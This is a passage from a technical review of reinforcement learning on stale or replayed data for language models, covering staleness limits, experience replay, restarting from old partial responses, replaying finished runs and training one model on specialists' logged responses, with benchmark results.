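| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Training was stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling the interval required roughly halving the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, so an unstable setting may look safe in a short test.

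The numbers are neat partly because the timing is coarse. Song, Xu and colleagues date a collapse by the first newly synchronised version of the model that performs badly, so at an interval of 32, any collapse in the first 32 updates is recorded at update 32. Most settings were run only once, although three runs of the larger model at that interval gave identical times. At Tian and colleagues' interval of 1,024, the limit would require a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Unless they trained that slowly, the limit can't be universal and must depend on the clipping, the model and the data.

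Other results show that the training method affects how much staleness is tolerable. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO became steadily worse as staleness rose from 8 to 32 updates, and it collapsed at 32. A method that controls the alignment of successive gradients remained stable. With Qwen3-8B and a staleness of 16 updates, this method scored 53.7, compared with 53.8 for training on fresh data.

*DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality when data are at most three updates old. In its logs, 58.9 per cent of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6 per cent of responses one update old. The older responses were also 47 per cent longer at the median, because long responses are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes. The gap in correctness disappeared within groups of similar difficulty, but the analysis defines difficulty by the pass rate, which partly guarantees similar pass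 rates within a group. Pass rates also don't measure how much a model learns from the responses.

A replay buffer lets a model train on the same stale data more than once. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that training needs fresh data. In the system it describes, some processors fill the buffer while others train on samples from it. According to *RL Experience Replay*, which summarises the paper, a well-tuned buffer matched ordinary training of Qwen2.5-7B on maths with up to 40 per cent less computation. It also delayed or prevented collapse, and it raised the chance of getting a correct answer within several attempts more than the chance of getting one on the first attempt.

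Their theory balances the compute needed to generate new responses against the noise from old and repeated ones. For a buffer of a given age, the best number of uses per response grows with the square root of the relative compute needed for generation. If that relative amount quadruples, each response should be used twice as many times. They also tried a loss with no importance ratio, which was more stable when reuse was high. Removing the ratio eliminates the variance it causes, but *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that the bias then grows with the difference between the policies.

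### Restarting from old states

Yang and colleagues use old responses as starting points. They first measured how often training with several updates per batch clips a token. The rate rose from about 1.8 tokens per 10,000 near the start of a response to 2.8 near the end, and the entropy of the next-token choice also rose. These figures fit their bound but don't test it directly, because clipping depends on a token's own ratio, while the bound concerns the prefix before that token.

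Another test compared responses written entirely by the fully trained model with responses in which an earlier version wrote the first half and the trained model finished. With eight or more attempts per problem, the two versions together solved more of the hard problems than the trained model did alone. The earlier version evidently reached useful partial solutions that the trained model rarely wrote.

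The Thinking Seeds method generates responses for the next T batches at once. It trains on the first batch as usual. For each later batch, it cuts the stored responses short and lets the current model continue them, so the new tokens need no correction for staleness. This changes the objective, because training starts from a mixture of prompts and partial responses. The old tokens can stay in the loss with token-level weights or serve only as context.

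On a set of programming problems, ordinary training scored 48.58. Thinking Seeds scored 50.20 when it also trained on the old tokens and 52.19 when it used them only as context. Both versions build their responses the same way, so the comparison supports keeping old states while leaving old actions out of the loss. On maths, where the old tokens stayed in the loss, the average rose from 48.30 to 51.16 for one model and from 53.77 to 54.45 for a smaller one. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and caution that the smaller gains may be within normal variation between runs.

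Restarts that kept 30 to 70 per cent of each old response gave similar results on maths, but keeping 90 per cent lowered the score to 49.67. Each training step took 10 to 20 per cent longer than usual.

### Replaying a finished run

Sheng and colleagues explain why repeating a reinforcement learning run on its stored responses made the model collapse. For each prompt, the replayed update climbs a multiple of

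−KL(π⁺‖π̂) + KL(π‖π̂)

where π is the policy that wrote the responses, π⁺ is its distribution over correct responses only, and π̂ is the replayed policy. The first term pulls π̂ towards the correct responses. The second pushes it away from the policy that wrote the data. While the two policies are identical, the second term has no gradient. Once a small numerical difference separates them, it can amplify that difference with every update.

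In a replay of a 1,000-step run of Qwen3-1.7B, performance on a maths benchmark collapsed by step 100. Capping the token-level weights at 2 delayed the collapse to about step 600.

Maximum-likelihood replay reverses the harmful push by making every stored response more likely, whether correct or wrong, without using rewards. A new model trained with one update per batch, in the original order, scored on average within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run on each of four benchmarks. The method needs no density ratio because it aims to reproduce the policies that generated the data.

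The order of the data therefore determines the model's final performance. When the model was trained on the batches in reverse order, its accuracy on the maths benchmark rose from about 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the batches came from earlier and weaker policies. Training repeatedly on only the last batch, which contained 0.1 per cent of the responses, brought the model within one point of the original run's final performance on all three benchmarks tested with this model. A smaller model on another task needed the last 50 batches to come that close.

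If the program pools several batches, a model that fits them perfectly reproduces the mixture of policies that generated them. In the A/B environment, a memoryless policy could match a mixed buffer's transitions but not its complete runs. With text, such a policy can match both, because each state contains the whole history. But imitation only recovers what those policies could already do, and the original run needed rewards to find the better responses.

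### Learning from other models' data

In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on data from several specialists. They used GRPO to train separate models for maths, programming and following instructions, which produced about 800,000 logged responses. They selected 140,000 of these, half successful and half unsuccessful.

REGEN gives successful responses full weight and weights failures by the ratio for the whole response, capped at 1. If the new model is a hundred times less likely to write a failed response than the model that wrote it, the weight is 0.01, so training does little to make that response even less likely. The cap also prevents very large weights. This addresses the danger that Tian and colleagues found in below-average responses.

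For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, REGEN scored 58.4 on one maths benchmark, against 57.3 for a method in which the specialists evaluate the student's own responses during training. The two methods tied at 62.2 on one programming benchmark, and REGEN scored 69.3 against 71.4 on another. REGEN processed about five times as many tokens per second because it needed neither new responses nor the specialists during training. With a student of 0.5 billion parameters, smaller than the models that wrote the data, REGEN matched or beat the other method on the maths and programming benchmarks, except the easier maths one.

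On the same balanced data, REGEN averaged 68.2 over five benchmarks, while GRPO with its usual clipping averaged 63.7. Imitating the successful responses, with no importance ratio, averaged 67.2, so most of the benefit came from those responses.
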